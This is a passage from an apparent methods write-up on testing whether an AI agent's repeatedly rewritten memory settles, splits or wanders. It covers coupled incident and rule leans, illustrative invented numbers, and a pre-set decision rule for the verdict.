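In the long runs, 31 copies end near −2.7, 14 near +2.5 and 2 near neutral, so no copy ends near the average of −1.0. The two main groups score about 19 and 28.5 out of 40, so neither has reached the end of the probe's scale. When the experimenter continues the runs for another 50 rewrites, no copy changes sides. The confident group is larger, which is consistent with a small writing bias towards confidence that moves the boundary between the basins slightly above neutral.

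**In Set C the routes disagree.** The planted notes give a gain of 0.80 and a straight line, which together predict a spread of 0.35 after 50 rewrites. The invented spread is 0.53, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.67, which fits neither the prediction nor a random walk.

The spread rises from 0.53 at rewrite 50 to 0.69 at rewrite 100. At a gain of 0.80 it should barely change over that interval, so something in the memory is fading more slowly than the planted notes did. The simplest alternative explanation is that the notes are noisier than estimated from the pilot, but more noise would widen the spread at every age without making it keep growing.

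The planted notes all described single incidents, while the long runs had also built up general rules. The experimenter therefore makes copies of two memories that both have a lean of 2, one made of incidents and the other of rules. After 20 rewrites, the average lean is 1.5 for the incident copies and 2.3 for the rule copies (these numbers are also invented). The two memories started with the same lean but changed differently, so the state needs a second number.

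Let u be the lean from incidents and v the lean from rules, and let the probe respond to their sum. Ignoring noise and writing bias, these equations reproduce the invented results:

u' = 0.96u + 0.02v

v' = 0.02u + 0.99v

Incidents alone lose 4% of their lean per rewrite and rules alone lose 1%, so either kind appears to settle when tested by itself. But if u = 1 and v = 2, then u' = 0.96 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 1 and v' = 0.02 × 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2. That mixture never fades, and noise makes the loop wander along it. The planted route measured the 0.96 correctly but missed the other three coefficients.

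Such interactions are plausible, at least for task performance. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 20.0% of simulated laboratory tasks with raw records in memory, 18.9% with inferred rules and summaries, and 7.2% with both. Gemma-4-31B-it did better with both (56.3%) than with either alone (51.7% and 46.7%).

### The decision rule

The experimenter should put the rule in the analysis code before collecting data, because the code may not match a written plan. Tallam recorded a rule that required an effect in both model families, but the script that produced the verdict accepted an effect in any single test. Both rules gave the same result in this case, and Tallam disclosed and corrected the mismatch.

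1. If either control drifts, stop and find out why.
2. The loop **settles** if the intervals for all three slopes (−3 to −1, −1 to 1 and 1 to 3) lie below 1, and the spread of the long runs matches the spread that the gain predicts.
3. It has **two end states** if the inner slope is above 1 and both outer slopes are below 1, and the long runs form two groups that persist when the runs continue.
4. It **wanders** if the whole interval for the gain lies between 0.95 and 1.05 and the variance of the long runs about doubles between rewrites 50 and 100. This takes about 430 trials per arm, because the experimenter has to rule out gains on both sides of 1.
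5. Otherwise the verdict is **"cannot tell"**.

In Set C, the verdict is "cannot tell" until the experimenter has planted rules and incidents separately and estimated all four numbers. The verdict is the same if the probe scores bunch up at either end of the scale. It is also the same if all three slopes are above 1, because the loop might still level off beyond the leans tested. Runs that are short compared with the half-life, which is about 225 rewrites for a 64-note memory with a gain of 0.9, are not enough on their own either.

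The most likely reason is a lack of data. Zou treats a difference within run-to-run variation as no result, including a 7-point fall in recall with a standard deviation of 7. That is prudent, but it doesn't show the effect is zero. Likewise, a measured gain of 0.96 with an interval from 0.89 to 1.03 is compatible with a loop that settles, wanders, or slowly diverges. Distinguishing 0.96 from 1 would take about 613 planted trials per arm.
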